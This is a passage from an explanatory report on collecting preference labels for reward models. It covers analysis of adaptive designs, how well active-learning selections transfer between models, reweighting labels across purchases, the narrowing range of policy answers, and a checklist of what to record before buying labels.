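Medical statisticians have no standard correction that the team could copy. In the systematic review *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (November 2026), Song, Williams and colleagues screened 450 records and found 36 studies of how to analyse response-adaptive experiments in health research. Some studies changed the rule for assigning patients so that ordinary analysis would remain reliable, while others changed the analysis, using exact tests for small samples, special bootstrap methods or weighted estimates. A few did both. Twenty-three used an adjusted final analysis, 12 relied on properties of the design, and one used a conventional analysis with no correction.

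The studies paid much more attention to tests than to estimates. The table counts only the studies for which each measure was relevant.

| Measure | Studies that reported a figure for it |
|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a real difference | 26 of 32 |
| Chance of a false positive | 23 of 32 |
| How often intervals contain the true value | 5 of 12 |
| Bias of the estimate | 8 of 35 |

This is unfortunate for a labelling team, which mostly needs estimates, such as its reward model's accuracy on health questions. The review may overstate the gap, because its search required terms related to hypothesis testing and could have missed studies only about estimation. The evidence comes mainly from theory and simulation, with just five applied studies.

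Two simulations in the review show that the chance of detecting a real difference depends heavily on the combination of allocation rule and analysis. In one, with 600 patients, an adaptive rule with a matching analysis detected the difference 85% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary randomization and a standard test. In the other, with 116 patients, a rule that assigned 88% of them to the better treatment detected the difference only 24% of the time, compared with 90% for an equal split.

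Song and colleagues recommend that simulations of adaptive designs report bias and interval coverage where relevant. The team can run such a simulation without buying any labels. It would choose plausible true rates, generate artificial labels from them, apply its own rules for moving the budget and stopping, and count how often its intervals contain those rates. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked the intervals in its ranking of language models in much the same way, using artificial scores and votes. If the team's 95% intervals contain the true rates only 85% of the time, it should fix its analysis before buying labels.

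### Will the next model be able to use these labels?

If the team uses one model's uncertainty to choose which labels to buy this year, those labels may be less useful for training a different model next year. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested this in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, with three kinds of text classifier on four datasets. They used each classifier to select the texts it was least certain about, then trained all three kinds on each selection.

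With labels on a fifth of the available texts, classifiers trained on texts they had selected themselves beat those trained on a random sample in 10 of 12 cases. Classifiers trained on texts that a different classifier had selected did so in only 10 of 24. When the task was finding names in text, selections transferred well in all four cases. Most differences were only a point or two, but selecting a dataset isn't worth the extra effort if it does no better than a random one.

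Newer models have more knowledge in common, which seems to help. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained on large amounts of text. Of 72 transfers from one model to another, 40 beat random sampling, 17 did worse and 15 showed no clear difference. Only 5 did worse when the researchers ignored the first 500 labels. But *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA could not stand in for each other when selecting data for a name-finding task, although they are similar in size and ability.

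Jelenić and colleagues found that choosing by uncertainty alone led to 11 bad transfers out of 24, while a method that also sought variety led to 2. Choosing by uncertainty alone tends to pick clusters of similar examples that are difficult for one model. A varied selection covers the whole range of difficult cases, which are roughly the same for different models. This favours D-optimal selection, which avoids near-duplicates, over picking the most uncertain pairs, though nobody appears to have tested either on transfer between reward models.

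van Tulder and Loog (2022) argue in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that no selection can suit every later model, because any rule that concentrates on some examples must neglect others that a future model may need. In their example, a simple classifier can separate two large groups of points but can never get two tiny groups right, so active learning with it selects few labels from the tiny groups. A more flexible classifier could learn those groups, so it does better when trained on a random sample than on that selection. Similarly, a reward model that can't distinguish real citations from invented ones will never be uncertain about citations, so a team that buys labels where the model is uncertain will buy few that could train its successor to tell them apart.

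Weights based on the recorded probabilities correct the bias only partly. They make the neglected examples count for more, but they can't add detail that the labels don't contain. In van Tulder and Loog's experiments, weighting sometimes made results worse because a few examples with very large weights dominated the training.

Recorded selection probabilities are also useful when a team combines two purchases. In *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019) treat both purchases as one sample and weight each label by the inverse of its average chance of selection. If last year's rule gave one kind of comparison a 1% chance and this year's gives it 20%, with pools of equal size, separate weighting would give the old labels a weight of 100 and the new ones 5. The average chance is 10.5%, so every such comparison gets a weight of about 9.5,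 and no single old label dominates. Their method also spends more of the new budget on comparisons the old rule rarely selected. They prove that it needs fewer labels than earlier methods, but the proof assumes that people would label an example the same way in both years.

### What the policy has stopped saying

On-policy collection leaves a gap that weights can't correct, because annotators can choose only between answers the policy gives. Suppose the policy writes a brief answer 20% of the time and a thorough one otherwise. With two answers per comparison, 32% of comparisons pair a brief answer with a thorough one, or 288 in a round of 900. If training cuts brief answers to 5%, that number falls to about 86, and at 1% it falls to about 18. If users then come to prefer brief answers, the team has almost no labels that could show it. The reward model can still be accurate on the answers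 that remain, so nothing in the data looks wrong.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that the choice of answers can be narrow before any such loop begins. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers were written to reflect different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose answers in English nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

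Drawing more answers at random did little to widen the range of values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included at least one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Training on sets written this way by a single model taught preferences for each kind of value better than training on ordinary answers from 21 models. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the answers, with 80% to 91% accuracy. The study covered only one point in time, so it doesn't show how fast the range narrows over repeated rounds.

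The team can use the same kind of request for some of its comparisons, naming the differences it cares about, such as length, tone or willingness to refuse, and can also include some answers from earlier policies. Its 40,000 old comparisons record people's choices among answers the current policy may no longer give, so relabelling a few of them each round would show whether people have started to prefer kinds of answers the policy has stopped giving. Deliberately varied answers are off-policy, so they are safer for training and checking a reward model than for DPO.

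### What to set aside and what to record

The team has to put these safeguards in place before it buys, because nobody can reconstruct a selection probability a year later. For each round of 900 labels, it could do the following:

1. **Set aside a random evaluation set.** The team draws 100 comparisons at random from the current policy's answers to current prompts. No selection rule touches them and no model trains on them. After four rounds there are 400, enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within about four points. The team should use other held-out labels to choose weights or settings, since picking the best of several results on this set would inflate the score.
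2. **Buy some training labels at random.** Of the remaining 800 labels, 160 could go to random comparisons. Every comparison then has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under purely random buying, so no weight is more than five times as large. If a chosen label is worth one and a half random ones, this costs about 7% of the information in the purchase. If random pairs train the model just as well, as Oh and colleagues found, it costs nothing.
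3. **Log how each comparison was chosen.** The log should contain the probability, the rule and its version, and a description of the pool, including the comparisons the rule passed over.
4. **Log where each answer came from.** This means the version of the model that wrote it, the instructions it received, and the probability it gave the answer. Without that probability, the team can't reweight the comparison later to match a new policy.
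5. **Log who judged it and how.** A code for the annotator, the time, the order of the two answers, the version of the guidelines and the design of the form are enough to check for most of the changes that can pass for drift, including fatigue, distress and gradual trends.

The logs cost almost nothing to keep, but the vendor may not supply annotator codes and timestamps unless the contract requires them.
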